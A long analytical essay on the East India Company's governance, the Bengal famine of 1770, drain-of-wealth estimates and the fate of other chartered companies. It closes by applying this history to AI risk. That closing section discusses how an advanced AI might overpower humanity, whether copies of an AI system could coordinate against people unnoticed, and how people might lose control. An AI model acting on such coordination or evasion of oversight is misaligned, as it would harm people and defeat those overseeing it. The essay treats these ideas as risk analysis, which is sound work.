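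These complaints turned into mutiny after the army introduced a new rifle. Soldiers loaded it by biting open a greased paper cartridge, and in January 1857 a rumour spread that the grease contained fat from cows and pigs, which would offend both Hindus and Muslims. The army let men use their own grease, but by then many suspected a plot to convert them to Christianity. In April, 85 cavalrymen at Meerut, near Delhi, refused the cartridges. A court-martial sentenced most of them to ten years' hard labour, and on 9 May their commander had them put in irons in front of the whole garrison. The next evening their comrades freed them, killed officers and European civilians, and rode to Delhi, where they proclaimed the aged Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, as their leader.

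Most of the Bengal army mutinied or was disarmed by British officers who feared that it would. The revolt spread well beyond the army in much of northern India. Landlords in Awadh joined because the Company had taken villages from them after the annexation. Members of ruling families whom Dalhousie had dispossessed also joined. He had annexed several states whose rulers died without a natural son, refusing to recognise adopted heirs as Indian custom did. The rani of Jhansi, one of the best-known rebel leaders, had lost her state this way. The Madras and Bombay armies mostly stayed loyal, and soldiers from the recently conquered Punjab helped the British retake Delhi in September. Fighting went on elsewhere into 1859.

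The Board of Control had been reading the Company's letters for more than seventy years, but it had no warning of the 1857 rebellion. Officials in Calcutta had not understood how angry their soldiers were, so they could not have told London. Ministers also shared the blame for the policy of annexation. They had approved the annexation of Awadh before Dalhousie carried it out, and his other annexations had gone through the same Board. The Company was largely right to complain that it was being punished for joint decisions.

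### 1858: what the Crown took over

Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* describes the transfer to the Crown as the outcome of the revolt, but adds that it was easy to arrange because power had been passing to Parliament since the 1770s. The transfer did indeed change little in London. A Secretary of State for India took over the powers of the directors and the Board of Control, and their clerks became his staff. From then on, one minister answered to Parliament for decisions that the two bodies had been able to blame on each other.

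Some of the safeguards in the 1858 Act dealt with old failures. The Secretary of State had a council of fifteen, most of whom had to have spent ten years in India. He could overrule them on most matters if he recorded his reasons, but he could not spend Indian revenue without a majority of their votes. If he ordered a war, he had to tell Parliament within three months, provided it was sitting. He also needed the consent of both Houses to charge India for a military operation beyond its frontiers, except to repel an invasion or meet another sudden emergency. If that rule had existed in 1838, Hobhouse would have had to ask Parliament to let India pay for his war in Afghanistan.

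The Act left one large gap, because orders of the kind that had gone through the secret committee, including orders about war, could still go to India without the council seeing them. Parliament would find out afterwards, much as before. Queen Victoria's proclamation to the people of India that November promised "no extension of our present territorial possessions", but Britain annexed Upper Burma in 1886 and made it part of British India.

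The Company's European soldiers complained that Parliament had transferred them to the Queen's service without asking them or paying them the usual bounty for joining her army. About 10,000 of them took their discharge in 1859 and went home.

### How the shareholders were paid

The shareholders did much better than the Company. In 1833 Parliament had promised them 10.5 per cent a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000, out of the taxes of India, in return for the Company's commercial property. Parliament could buy them out by paying £200 for every £100 of stock. The 1858 Act preserved the dividend and charged it, along with all the Company's debts, to "the Revenues of India alone", so British taxpayers were not liable for any of it. Indians also paid the salaries of the Secretary of State and his council in London.

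The 1833 Act had put £2 million of the Company's money into a fund to help buy the Company's stock later. The fund was to collect interest until it reached £12 million. It would have had to earn about 4.6 per cent a year, more than British government bonds usually paid, to reach that sum by 1874, when Parliament redeemed the stock and dissolved the Company.

Between 1834 and 1874, dividends on the Company's stock totalled about £25 million, roughly four times its face value. Someone who held £1,000 of stock throughout received £105 every year, including the year of the uprising, and £2,000 at the end.

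## Who was harmed, before and after Parliament took control

Historians know much less about how the Company's subjects fared than about how its shareholders did, because for most of the period nobody in India counted the population, recorded deaths or measured incomes. But officials kept careful accounts of the land tax, which are the best surviving evidence on the Bengal famine of 1769–70, the worst disaster of Company rule.

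### The Bengal famine

Bengal's main rice crop ripened in December and needed rain in the autumn. The crop of 1768 had partly failed, so prices were already high when the rains stopped early in September 1769. An Indian official wrote that the rice fields had become "like fields of dried straw". W. W. Hunter, a British administrator, reconstructed the famine from the Company's records in *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868). He found that for months the council in Calcutta treated it mainly as a threat to revenue. The governor, Harry Verelst, left office on 24 December without warning London that a famine was coming. His successor, John Cartier, wrote in late January 1770 that one district would need a small tax cut, and ten days later that the revenue was still coming in. By May the council reported that more than a third of the people of Purnea, in the north, were dead. Families sold their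 cattle and tools, ate their seed grain, and sold their children until nobody would buy any more.

Governments in Bengal commonly reduced the land tax or lent money to farmers after a bad harvest. Local officials kept asking the council to do so, and it nearly always refused. In the year of the drought, it waived £65,355 of the £1,380,269 land tax, less than 5 per cent. In April 1770, on the advice of its Indian finance minister, Muhammad Reza Khan, it raised the tax demand for the following year by 10 per cent.

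These percentages alone are slightly misleading. The council had set the demand for 1769–70 below the previous year's receipts, so the increase only restored the old level. The amounts the Company actually collected, shown below, are more informative. They come from a letter by Warren Hastings that Hunter printed, except the first, which I converted from Hunter's total in pounds at ten rupees to the pound.

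| Year, from April | Net land revenue (million rupees) |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15.3 |
| 1769–70, the drought | 13.1 |
| 1770–71, the famine | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | 15.3 |

Revenue rose while people were starving, and a year later it had returned to its normal level. If a third of the population had died, as Hastings believed, the survivors were paying 50 percent more per head. Hastings told the directors in November 1772 that the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former Standard". He blamed a tax called *najay*, which made villagers pay the rent of neighbours who had died or fled. The custom was old and hardly mattered in ordinary years, but after the famine it fell hardest on the villages that had lost the most people. Hastings called it an insupportable burden, though in the same letter he congratulated himself on the collections.

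The council first set the Company's contribution to relief at £4,000 over six months, for a population it estimated at 30 million. Hunter's most generous total for the Company's contribution is £9,000, and the Company made £6,759 by selling imported rice. At the time, the Company had an agreement to pay the British Treasury £400,000 a year. Districts where 20,000 people were dying each month received 150 rupees, or about £15.

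The council also banned hoarding and stopped grain exports, but people in Bengal accused the Company's staff of profiteering. They said its agents stopped boats carrying rice and forced peasants to sell even their seed. The directors repeatedly demanded the culprits' names and suspected "persons of some rank" in their own service, but never got a proper investigation. The Company tried only one high official for profiteering, Reza Khan, who had helped to expose the English dealers, and it acquitted him.

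The Company did not cause the drought, and it still shared power in Bengal with the nawab. Roy points out in *Did the British loot India?* that the two therefore shared responsibility for any misdeeds. Indian officials assessed and collected most of the tax, and one of them recommended the increase. But the council in Calcutta could have refused the increase, and it had the money to do much more for the starving.

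### How many people died

Hastings wrote that "at least one-third" of Bengal's inhabitants had died in the famine of 1770. He had toured part of the province but had no census, and officials had been repeating similar fractions since May 1770. Hunter applied Hastings's fraction to a population of about 30 million and got ten million deaths, a figure many later writers have copied.

Hunter's own figures make it hard to believe that only 20 million people survived. He reports that estimates of the population twenty years later ranged from 24 to 30 million. To reach those numbers, the population would have had to grow by between a fifth and a half, at a time when officials were still complaining of empty villages. Some of the missing had probably fled and come back.

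The historian Rajat Datta, who has worked through the district revenue papers, puts the deaths at about 1.2 million, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population. The famine was worst in northern Bengal and Bihar, while the south-east had a surplus, so a fraction from Purnea cannot be applied to the whole province. The demographer Tim Dyson gives no figure of his own, but he also finds ten million deaths "barely credible" and doubts even five million. He notes that many of the Company's administrators seldom left Calcutta, that cultivators often migrated in bad years, and that births fall during a famine, which also reduces the population.

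The lower estimates are more convincing, though Datta's is also imprecise. Even 1.2 million deaths would be a catastrophe. The famine fell heavily on the spinners, weavers and silk producers who made the goods the Company exported, because they had no stores of grain and had to buy food at famine prices.

### The transfer of wealth to Britain

Hastings's letter also contains an early version of the argument that British rule drained India of money. He wrote that officials under the nawabs had plundered the taxpayers and one another but had spent the proceeds in Bengal, and that only a small surplus had gone to Delhi. Indian nationalists later developed the argument, and the economists Utsa and Prabhat Patnaik are now its best-known defenders.

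*The Drain of Wealth*, by Patnaik and Patnaik, uses the example of a peasant to explain how the Company got Indian goods for nothing. The peasant pays one Company agent 100 rupees in tax, and another agent later uses 50 of those rupees to buy cloth and rice from him. He thinks he has made an ordinary sale, but he has been paid with his own money. The Company ships the goods to Britain, which never has to pay for them.

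Something like this did happen after 1765. The Company had been sending silver to Asia to pay for its purchases. Its bullion shipments to India averaged £586,000 a year between 1734 and 1760, but less than £18,000 a year between 1772 and 1785. An official British trade report for 1790 described the excess of imports from India as "so much additional wealth to our public stock".

The Patnaiks measure the drain in two ways. For 1765 to 1836 they use Britain's trade deficit with Asia excluding China, which totals £270 million. For 1837 to 1900 they use the spending abroad that the government of India charged to Indian taxpayers, including interest, military costs and pensions, which totals £597 million. They add 5 per cent interest a year from the middle of each period to 2020. This produces £13.4 trillion, or $64.8 trillion. Oxfam has adopted the figure, and Roy (2025) objects to this in *The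 Raj extracted $65 trillion from us*. An earlier estimate by Utsa Patnaik, which Al Jazeera's *How Britain stole $45 trillion from India* publicised, used the same kind of compounding for 1765 to 1938.

Nearly all of the $64.8 trillion (£13.4 trillion) is interest, since the original sums add up to only £867 million. At 3 per cent interest, the same method gives about £234 billion, less than a fiftieth as much. The Patnaiks also convert pounds to dollars at an old rate of $4.84. At the 2020 rate of about $1.28, £13.4 trillion would be roughly $17 trillion.

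Roy rejects the whole concept. Drawing on Bowen's research, he says that less than a fifth of Bengal's revenue went into the export trade, and that the share fell to zero well before 1783 because wars used up the money. He counts only the profit the Company sent home as a loss, and leaves out the cloth because the Company paid the weavers. Assuming that profit was 5 per cent of the money invested, he gets an average of about £28,000 a year, when India's income was nearly £150 million. For the later period, he argues that government payments to Britain were rarely above 1 per cent of national income and mostly bought something useful, such as loans at lower interest than India could get at home.

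Roy's £28,000 greatly understates what Britain gained from Bengal because it leaves out the private fortunes that officials sent home. In 1771–72 alone, the Company became liable for nearly £1.6 million in bills, mostly for such remittances. His point about the weavers is true but doesn't answer the Patnaiks. When the Company paid weavers out of Bengal's taxes, the weavers got their wages, but Bengal as a whole received nothing from abroad for the cloth. The Patnaiks, however, overstate India's losses when they count interest on railway loans entirely as a loss, since India did get the railways.

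Their figures are more useful without the interest. The £270 million is about £3.75 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of Roy's figure for Indian income. That was a heavy loss for a poor country over seventy years, and in the early decades it fell mostly on Bengal. How much poorer it made India depends partly on what Indian rulers would have done with the money, and Roy doubts they would have invested it.

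Roy also says that the idea of a drain died in the 1970s, but economists outside the nationalist tradition have since taken it up. *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (Nievas and Piketty, 2025) reconstructs the balance of payments of 57 countries and regions from 1800. A summary of the results (World Inequality Database, 2025) includes Indian tax revenue among the permanent transfers that helped Europe cover its early trade deficits.

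Parliament's growing control changed the form of these transfers but did not end them. From 1785 the Company was again sending more than £500,000 a year in bullion to India, so it was paying for some of its purchases there with money from abroad. But Parliament made Indians pay for putting down the uprising of 1857. By the Patnaiks' figures, India's sterling debt rose from £4 million in 1856 to £35 million in 1861 and £135 million by 1901.

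### Opium

The Company also raised money from opium, which did much of its harm in China. China had banned opium imports, except as medicine, in 1729. In the 1770s Hastings gave the Company a monopoly of Bengal's opium, and in 1781 he sent shipments to China himself, according to Robins. The Company later kept its own ships out of the smuggling and auctioned the opium in Calcutta to private traders, who carried it to the Chinese coast. It advanced money to peasants to grow poppies and bought the crop at a price it had set. Patnaik and Patnaik write that it coerced the growers and paid them very little.

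The silver that Chinese buyers paid for opium helped Britain pay for its tea. By the mid-nineteenth century, opium made up about 40 per cent of India's exports and brought in roughly a seventh of the government's revenue.

Parliament had several chances to stop the opium trade. A Commons committee considered the monopoly in 1832 and advised keeping it because the revenue was too important to lose. When China destroyed British traders' opium in 1839, ministers went to war, and a motion criticising their conduct failed in the Commons by nine votes. The Crown kept the monopoly after 1858, and exports to China peaked around 1880. Britain did not agree to phase them out until 1907.

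### What changed after the Acts

The clearest improvement was in the conduct of senior officials under Cornwallis. His permanent land tax also stopped the government from raising Bengal's taxes whenever it needed money for a war. But by one estimate, he set the tax about 20 per cent above what was demanded before 1757.

Reforms at the top did not always reach the villages. In the 1850s an inquiry at Madras found that the Company's Indian revenue agents were torturing farmers to make them pay.

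Supervision by the Board of Control did not prevent famines either. In 1832–33, drought and heavy taxes led to a famine at Guntur, north of Madras, that killed about 150,000 of the district's 500,000 people. This was close to the share of Bengal's people who, according to Hastings, died in the famine of 1770.

Hunter thought scrutiny had improved famine relief over time. In 1770 the directors criticised the grain dealing but seemed satisfied with the tiny sums their council had spent on relief. By the famine of 1837–38, English newspapers in India were attacking the government's efforts, and by 1866 the British public was paying attention too. But the scrutiny came mostly from English readers and could not make up for late decisions.

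### Famines under the Crown

| Famine | Who governed | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1769–70 | The Company and the nawab | 1–10 million |
| Guntur, 1832–33 | The Company, under the Board of Control | 150,000 |
| Orissa, 1866 | The Crown | At least 1 million |
| Southern and western India, 1876–78 | The Crown | 5.6–9.6 million |

The totals are not directly comparable because the areas differ so much in size, but they are no evidence that the end of Company rule made people safer from famine. In Orissa, officials waited for private merchants to bring in rice. The region had poor roads, and the monsoon had closed its ports by the time the government realised that the merchants were not coming. The government eventually imported 40,000 tons of grain and spent about £950,000 on relief, roughly a hundred times what the Company had spent in 1770, but about a third of the people of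 Orissa still died. Hunter criticised the controls of 1770, arguing that free trade in grain would have attracted supplies and made people ration themselves early. The Orissa famine weakens his argument, because free trade could do little for a place that traders could not reach.

The government showed in 1873–74 that it could prevent mass death. When the crops failed in Bihar, it imported large amounts of rice from Burma, and very few people starved. Critics then attacked officials for spending too much. In the much larger famine that began in 1876, the government set extremely low wages on its relief works and let merchants keep exporting grain. A commission reported in 1880, and the provinces adopted rules telling officials when and how to begin relief. Even so, famines killed millions more between 1896 and 1900.

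In Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), Roy argues that extreme drought triggered the late-nineteenth-century famines. Such droughts were not unusual in the region, he says, but after 1900 they stopped causing mass deaths. Elsewhere he gives much of the credit to railways, which could carry food into dry districts. *Famine in Bengal*, which compares the famine of 1770 with one in the Chotanagpur hills in 1897, takes a less favourable view of modernisation, arguing that in many parts of India commercial farming left people poorer and more vulnerable to famine.

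In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Hickel replies to Roy that Indian death rates were higher on average in the 1900s and 1910s than in the 1880s. He estimates between 29 and 89 million excess deaths in those two decades. The range is wide because it depends on what death rate counts as normal. The period also includes the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed at least 12 million people in India. Hickel's figures are good evidence that Indians' health remained terrible, but they don't refute Roy's narrower claim about droughts. If Roy is right, the improvement still came more than forty years after the Crown took over. In 1943, during the Second World War, another great famine in Bengal killed up to three million people.

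### Direct and indirect rule

Comparing regions of India avoids some of the difficulties of comparing centuries. Under the Company and then the Crown, British officials governed some areas directly and left others to Indian princes who accepted British supremacy. But Iyer (2002), in *The Long-term Impact of Colonial Rule*, found that the British had preferred areas with good farmland for direct rule, so a simple comparison would mix up the effects of British government with those of fertile soil.

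The economist Lakshmi Iyer avoided this problem by using Lord Dalhousie's policy, between 1848 and 1856, of annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Whether a prince left a son in those years was largely a matter of luck and had little to do with his land. Iyer could therefore estimate the effect of annexation by comparing places where a ruler had died without an heir with places where none had.

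Iyer's *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010) reports that areas under direct rule had significantly fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence than areas under indirect rule. She also found more poverty and infant mortality in the directly ruled areas, but similar literacy, according to a summary in the Cato Institute's *Impact of Colonial Institutions on Economic Growth and Development in India*. She had no figures for income by district. Jha and Talathi, in their 2021 paper of the same title as the Cato summary, used satellite images of night-time lights as a substitute and found 39 per cent less light per head in the directly ruled districts in 1993. If the British had taken the better land, those districts should have had an advantage.

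These results count against Roy's view that the princes were no better at investing in their people, but we can learn little from them about the Company. Iyer's method depends on a handful of states, including Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur, that the Company annexed in its last ten years. The Crown then governed them for about ninety years, and independent India for several decades more, before anyone counted the schools. The princes were also under some British control. They had British Residents at their courts and could lose their thrones for governing badly, which may be one reason some governed well. Iyer's study therefore compares two kinds of British rule, and it can't show what India would have been like without the British.

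### What would have happened otherwise

Without the Company, Bengal might have stayed under its nawabs or fallen to the Marathas, and Mysore might have dominated the south. The French might have conquered much of India instead. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so nobody can measure the harm the Company did by comparing them with what happened.

Conditions before the conquest provide only a rough baseline for judging later harm. Bengal had suffered food shortages and destructive Maratha raids under the nawabs. In *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), a critic of Roy traces the common claim that severe famines came only once in fifty years before British rule to a list that Alexander Loveday published in 1914. The list is useful, but chroniclers in earlier centuries surely missed many famines that a British district officer would have reported. Some peasants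 who fled Bengal in 1770 went to places such as Awadh and Nepal, so they thought they would be better off under another ruler, or at least nearer to food.

Comparisons before and after the Acts have a similar weakness, because Parliament's control of the Company was only one of many influences on how many people went hungry. Between 1770 and 1900, India also gained railways and lost much of its textile industry to British factories, which both affected hunger.

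Particular decisions are easier to judge. However the Marathas would have governed Bengal, the tax increase of April 1770 was wrong because it came after a failed harvest, when governments there usually cut the tax.

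## How other chartered companies ended, and what one case can show

One company's history cannot show how common its fate was, but other chartered companies also governed territory and made war. *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman 2020) uses Stern's term "company-states" for them and traces their history from the early seventeenth century to the European conquest of Africa. All of them eventually lost their powers of government, usually because of debt, rivalry between states or the wishes of white settlers, and seldom because of how they treated the people they ruled.

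The dates below run from each company's charter to the loss of its governing powers.

| Company | Main powers | Dates | How its rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | War, treaties, forts, courts; monopoly of Dutch trade with Asia | 1602–1796 | Bankruptcy and nationalisation |
| Royal African Company | Forts, troops, courts; monopoly of English trade with West Africa until 1698 | 1672–1752 | Competition and debt |
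| Hudson's Bay Company | Forts, courts, war on non-European peoples; monopoly of trade around Hudson Bay | 1670–1870 | Purchase |
| Royal Niger Company | Taxes, courts and armed police on the lower Niger | 1886–1899 | Purchase |
| British South Africa Company | Taxes, courts and armed police in present-day Zimbabwe and Zambia | 1889–1924 | Purchase, after a settlers' vote |

### How each company lost its powers

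The Dutch company could make war from the start. In 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the Banda Islands, in present-day Indonesia, where nearly all the world's nutmeg grew. His soldiers killed, enslaved or drove out the inhabitants. *Colonisation and Cultivation*, a study of nutmeg growing on the islands, calls this "genocide". Historians have often written that about 14,000 of the 15,000 islanders died. Marjolein van Pagee believed this when she began her book on the conquest, but descendants of the islanders then told her their ancestors had moved to other islands before the killing, as she explains in Histori Bersama's *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*. Coen reported about 2,500 deaths from hunger, misery or the sword. He was following instructions from the directors in the Netherlands, who had told him to subdue the islands.

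The Dutch government did little to hold back the Dutch East India Company. In his historical chapter of the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, F. S. Gaastra writes that the company generally enjoyed the support of the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces. The first charter entitled investors to their money back after ten years. The directors kept the money, and the States General sided with them. When the charter came up for renewal, towns and provinces bargained for seats on the board. Nobody raised the situation in Asia in these negotiations until late in the eighteenth century, and even then, Gaastra writes, it did not amount to real criticism.

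By that time the company was failing as a business. Its operations in Asia had lost money every year since about 1700, and it depended on its sales in Europe. War with Britain in 1780 stopped its ships from coming home, and its credit collapsed. The States of Holland, the largest province's assembly, gave it 21 million guilders in 1788 on the basis of a reform plan. Two years later the company owed 91.1 million in the Netherlands alone, according to *The Activities of S.C. Nederburgh as Commissioner-General (1791–1799)* (1985). After the French invaded, a new Dutch republic dismissed the directors in 1796 and let the charter expire at the end of the century. The state took over the company's debts and colonies, and ruled the colonies until the 1940s.

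Charles II chartered the Royal African Company to trade in gold, ivory and slaves. Between 1680 and 1688 it shipped about 60,000 Africans across the Atlantic, and nearly a quarter of them died on the way. The company was weak on land. The historian Linda Colley, reviewing *Outsourcing Empire* for the London Review of Books, notes that it depended on West African rulers for protection and for captives, and that six of every ten men it sent to Africa died in their first year. Private traders ignored its monopoly. In 1698 Parliament opened the trade to anyone who paid a duty towards the company's forts, and in 1752 it dissolved the company and gave the forts to a new association of merchants. These changes did not help the captives, and English slave trading grew after 1698 because Parliament had ended the monopoly on a business that many others wanted to join.

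The Hudson's Bay Company was the mildest of the five and lasted longest. It had only about sixty agents in the 1670s, and the Cree and other peoples who sold it furs could have thrown it out. It also discouraged settlers, and eventually lost its charter as a result. By the 1860s it claimed a twelfth of the world's land, with some 13,000 white inhabitants, and politicians in London and Canada feared that the United States would move in. The new Canadian government paid £300,000 for the territory and left the company its trading posts and a share of the farmland. Neither side consulted the people who lived there. The Métis of the Red River, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, turned back the incoming governor in 1869 and set up their own government before agreeing to terms. The company continued as a retailer until its last department stores closed in 2025.

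The two African companies of the late nineteenth century lasted a much shorter time. George Goldie's Royal Niger Company received a charter in 1886 that forbade a trading monopoly, but Goldie created one by charging rivals heavy duties and licence fees. The people of Brass, in the Niger delta, had lived by trading upriver. They sacked the company's port at Akassa in 1895, and the Royal Navy burned their towns in retaliation. Two years later the company's troops defeated the emirates of Nupe and Ilorin. Meanwhile, French soldiers were advancing from the west, and a company could not afford a war with France. The British government raised its own force for the region and bought out Goldie's shareholders for £865,000.

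Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate, obtained the charter of the British South Africa Company in 1889. In 1893 its men used machine guns to destroy the Ndebele kingdom, in what is now Zimbabwe, and then took much of its land and cattle. At the end of 1895 the company's administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, led about 500 men into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic, to support a rising that never happened. The Boers captured them within days. The company ruled for almost thirty more years without paying its shareholders a dividend. In 1922 the voters of Southern Rhodesia, nearly all of them white, chose to govern themselves. Britain paid the company £3.75 million and took over Northern Rhodesia directly.

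### Restraint or inheritance

In *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (2020), Phillips and Sharman argue that these companies declined because, from the mid-eighteenth century, larger wars forced them to spend more on soldiers and administration than their trade could support. European states were also learning to govern at a distance. They hired salaried officials by examination and suppressed piracy themselves, so merchants no longer needed private navies. Governments had given the companies powers that they could not use themselves, and now they were able to take those powers back. This explanation gives little weight to any wish to restrain the companies.

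This fits the Niger and Hudson Bay well. In both places a government decided that a company was too weak to keep out a foreign rival, not that it was too strong. The Dutch case is closer to inheritance, since the state took over a bankrupt company that it had been propping up. The English company's end in 1858 had elements of both, but Parliament had been tightening its supervision for decades, which the Dutch authorities had hardly attempted.

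*Outsourcing Empire* argues, according to Blumlo's (2022) review, that nineteenth-century governments kept the new companies on "a short leash" and refused to give up control of warfare. After Jameson's raid, the British government did put its own officer in command of the South Africa company's armed forces. But it had imposed no comparable penalty for the destruction of the Ndebele kingdom two years earlier, and the Niger company conquered two emirates a year after the raid. The government restrained companies when they threatened to embroil Britain with other white governments, but otherwise left them fairly free.

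Some kings kept control of their companies from the start. The rulers of France, Portugal and Denmark wanted private money for overseas expansion but would not let investors run the business. French kings promised shareholders control of the management and security for their capital, then broke every promise. According to Phillips and Sharman, the shares became so unattractive that nobles could pay off fines by buying them. Royal control was effective, but it mostly produced small, failing companies. It did not always prevent aggression, as Dupleix's wars in southern India showed.

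### One record, four rates

The English company and the five in the table make six cases. To calculate a base rate from them, a researcher would first have to choose which outcome to count.

| Outcome | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A state eventually removed or took over its powers | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| The same, within fifty years of the charter | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Its rule ended without conquest or mass death | 1 of 6 | 17% |
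| A state stopped it before conquest or mass death | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The 100 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. No chartered company governs a country today, so when the outcome has no deadline, any list of them will produce the same figure. If the outcome had to occur within fifty years, only the two African companies of the 1880s would count, and they faced a much stronger British state than their predecessors had.

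The third row needs more judgement. The English, Dutch, Niger and South Africa companies all made conquests. The Royal African Company conquered very little, but thousands of people died on its ships, and it would be wrong to leave them out. A researcher who counted only conquest would find two successes out of six, the Royal African Company and the Hudson's Bay Company. Counting the deaths as well leaves only the Hudson's Bay Company, and someone could object to that one too, because it claimed an enormous territory from peoples who had never given it up.

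The Hudson's Bay Company, in the last row, is not evidence of successful state control either, because no government stopped it from carrying out a planned conquest. Its restraint came from weakness and self-interest. It had few men, it needed its suppliers alive and willing to trade, and settlers would have spoiled the fur business.

Whether an organisation counts as "reliably constrained" depends on which of the four meanings is used. Someone who means eventual authority can cite the first row, someone who means control before grave harm can cite the last, and both will have their facts right. People who seem to be divided into optimists and pessimists may differ only in which meaning they use.

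### Why none of the rates is worth much

All six companies ended up under a state, but six cases are too few to show that this outcome was nearly certain. If each company had a 61 per cent chance of ending up under a state, independently of the others, all six would still do so about one time in twenty (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). By the same arithmetic, the zero in the last row is just about compatible with states having had a 39 per cent chance of stopping each company in time.

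The cases are not independent either. Founders copied their charters from one another. The Dutch East India Company inspired a Dutch West India Company in 1621, and the English company's profits encouraged Charles II to charter the Royal African and Hudson's Bay companies. In the late nineteenth century, some founders reused the early charters word for word. Phillips and Sharman describe the company-state as a "transferrable template", according to a review in Connections. Five of the six companies also answered to the British state. If Britain became capable of governing distant territory in the nineteenth century, that one change helps to explain four of the endings, and counting it four times exaggerates the evidence. If the six companies amount to about three independent cases, a perfect score is compatible with a chance as low as 37 per cent.

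The list is also skewed towards famous companies. People remember the English company because it conquered India and the Dutch one because it dominated the spice trade. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Outsourcing Empire*, only these two were even "remotely successful". Colley finds many of the others "puny and ephemeral", and the reviewer for Connections complains that Phillips and Sharman treat the lesser companies haphazardly. Swedish, Danish and Genoese merchants formed East India companies that never conquered a country. Adding those three would raise the third rate from one in six to four in nine (44 per cent).

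Whether 44 per cent is a better estimate depends on the question. The small companies had few soldiers and little money, so their record is a poor guide to what happens when an organisation becomes powerful. But leaving them out creates another problem, because a government that kept a company small would also have kept it obscure, and a list of famous companies would miss that success. To fix this, a researcher would have to list every charter that a European state granted, record how much force each company could muster, and only then look at what became of it. Phillips and Sharman did not set out to do this, since their subject is how the companies shaped relations between states.

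The counts also depend on which cases are included. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private possession from 1885 until the Belgian state took it over in 1908, after forced labour, violence and disease had killed many people, probably millions. Phillips and Sharman treat it as a hybrid of public and private power but not as a company-state. Including it would add a seventh success to the first row and a sixth failure to the third.

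The last difficulty is that some failures leave nobody to record them. Banda came closer to this than any other case here. Most of the surviving documents about the conquest are the company's own, and van Pagee learned of the earlier migration only because the families who left remembered it. If everyone had stayed and died, the wrong figure might well have gone uncorrected.

A disaster that killed everyone would leave no historians to record it. Suppose a hundred worlds each charter a company, and in ten of them the company wipes out humanity. Historians survive only in the other ninety, and all of them find that no company has ever caused human extinction. They would find the same if fifty worlds had been lost. Philosophers disagree about how far survival should count as evidence that the risk was low, but the absence of extinctions from the historical record cannot by itself settle how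 high the risk was. A better argument about the chartered companies rests on what they were able to do. The largest had a few hundred thousand soldiers with muskets, and most had far fewer, so none could have killed everyone even if its directors had wanted to. This argument would be just as strong if only one company had ever existed.

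## Whether the Company's history applies to AI

The chartered companies could not have wiped out humanity, because they had only ships, muskets and human soldiers. AI may have no such limit, so anyone who applies their history to AI has to say what an AI could do. The danger also depends on what the Company is compared with. Grace compares corporations with AI systems, which even a law-abiding firm could build and then lose control of. Stanger and Dalrymple compare the Company with technology firms, which could escape their government's control by using AI systems that remain perfectly under their own.

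### An AI system as the Company

Critics replied to Grace in 2022 that corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small share of the human race, and its employees want different things, so it spends much of its effort getting them to work together. The critics also objected that Grace had discussed AI somewhat more capable than the best human. They expect developers to go much further, because some things people want, such as an end to all disease, are extremely hard to achieve, and competition makes other goals harder. For example, if one political party has an excellent AI for placing election advertisements, its opponent needs a better one to win. The critics argue that if this continues, some system will eventually be able to overpower everyone.

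The Company's history contradicts part of this reply, because most of its soldiers were Indian. An organisation can subdue a much larger population if it can pay some of the people to fight the others. But the critics are right that the Company had no way to make its people cleverer. Indian rulers copied its infantry drill within a generation, and the Company beat them mostly because it had more revenue.

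Others who study AI risk have compared corporations and AI in more detail. A corporation far outperforms an individual only at work that many people can share. An aircraft manufacturer can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but if a firm the size of Microsoft had played Go in 2010, it would have played about as well as its best player. Hiring more people does not make a corporation think faster. The Company was slower than the people in it, since a governor could wait more than a year for an answer from London. A corporation can also do little to improve its employees' minds. An AI system might run much faster than a person, copy itself and rewrite its own software.

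Another objection is that Grace should have looked at governments, which are larger and more powerful than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have brought disaster on huge numbers of people. Corporations might have done the same if governments had let them. The Company was both a corporation and a government. In London, under a stronger state, it lobbied, paid and eventually complied. In Bengal, where nobody on the spot could overrule it, it raised the tax demand during a famine. This suggests that people can live with corporations largely because states are stronger, and a state might not be stronger than an advanced AI. Grace can still reply that neither governments nor the Company have ended the world, though if they had, nobody would be alive to discuss the question.

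Her defenders respond more convincingly that a system that could take over today's world might not be able to take over a later one, because people will learn to control AI as they use it and can set some systems to watch others. Modern soldiers are far deadlier than soldiers with swords, but none can take over a country alone, because other soldiers have the same weapons, and a coup needs many people to trust one another in secret.

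Much therefore depends on whether AI systems would work together against people. Indian rulers together had enough soldiers to stop the Company, but their alliances kept breaking up. The Company's three presidencies quarrelled too, yet Bengal sent money and troops when Madras was in danger. Copies of one AI system would have more in common than the presidencies did, which should make cooperation easier. They would still have to arrange it without anyone noticing.

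Grace's critics add that a sudden jump in AI ability would leave no time for such a balance to develop. They also think people could lose control without any takeover. Humans might still own everything on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted, much as the nawabs remained governors of Bengal in name.

### What made the Company governable

Britain never had to fight the Company, because the Company depended on Britain in several ways. An AI system would be certain to share only one of these dependencies, the need for supplies that other people control.

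The Company's senior officials were British, and most of them meant to retire in Britain. Burke complained that this left them with no stake in Bengal, but it also meant that their families, fortunes and reputations would eventually be within Parliament's reach. No governor-general used his army to make himself an independent king. An AI system has no family or home country. Its developers try to give it suitable aims in training, and if they succeed, those aims might restrain it more strongly than plans to retire in Britain restrained the Company's officials. But developers cannot yet reliably check whether they have succeeded.

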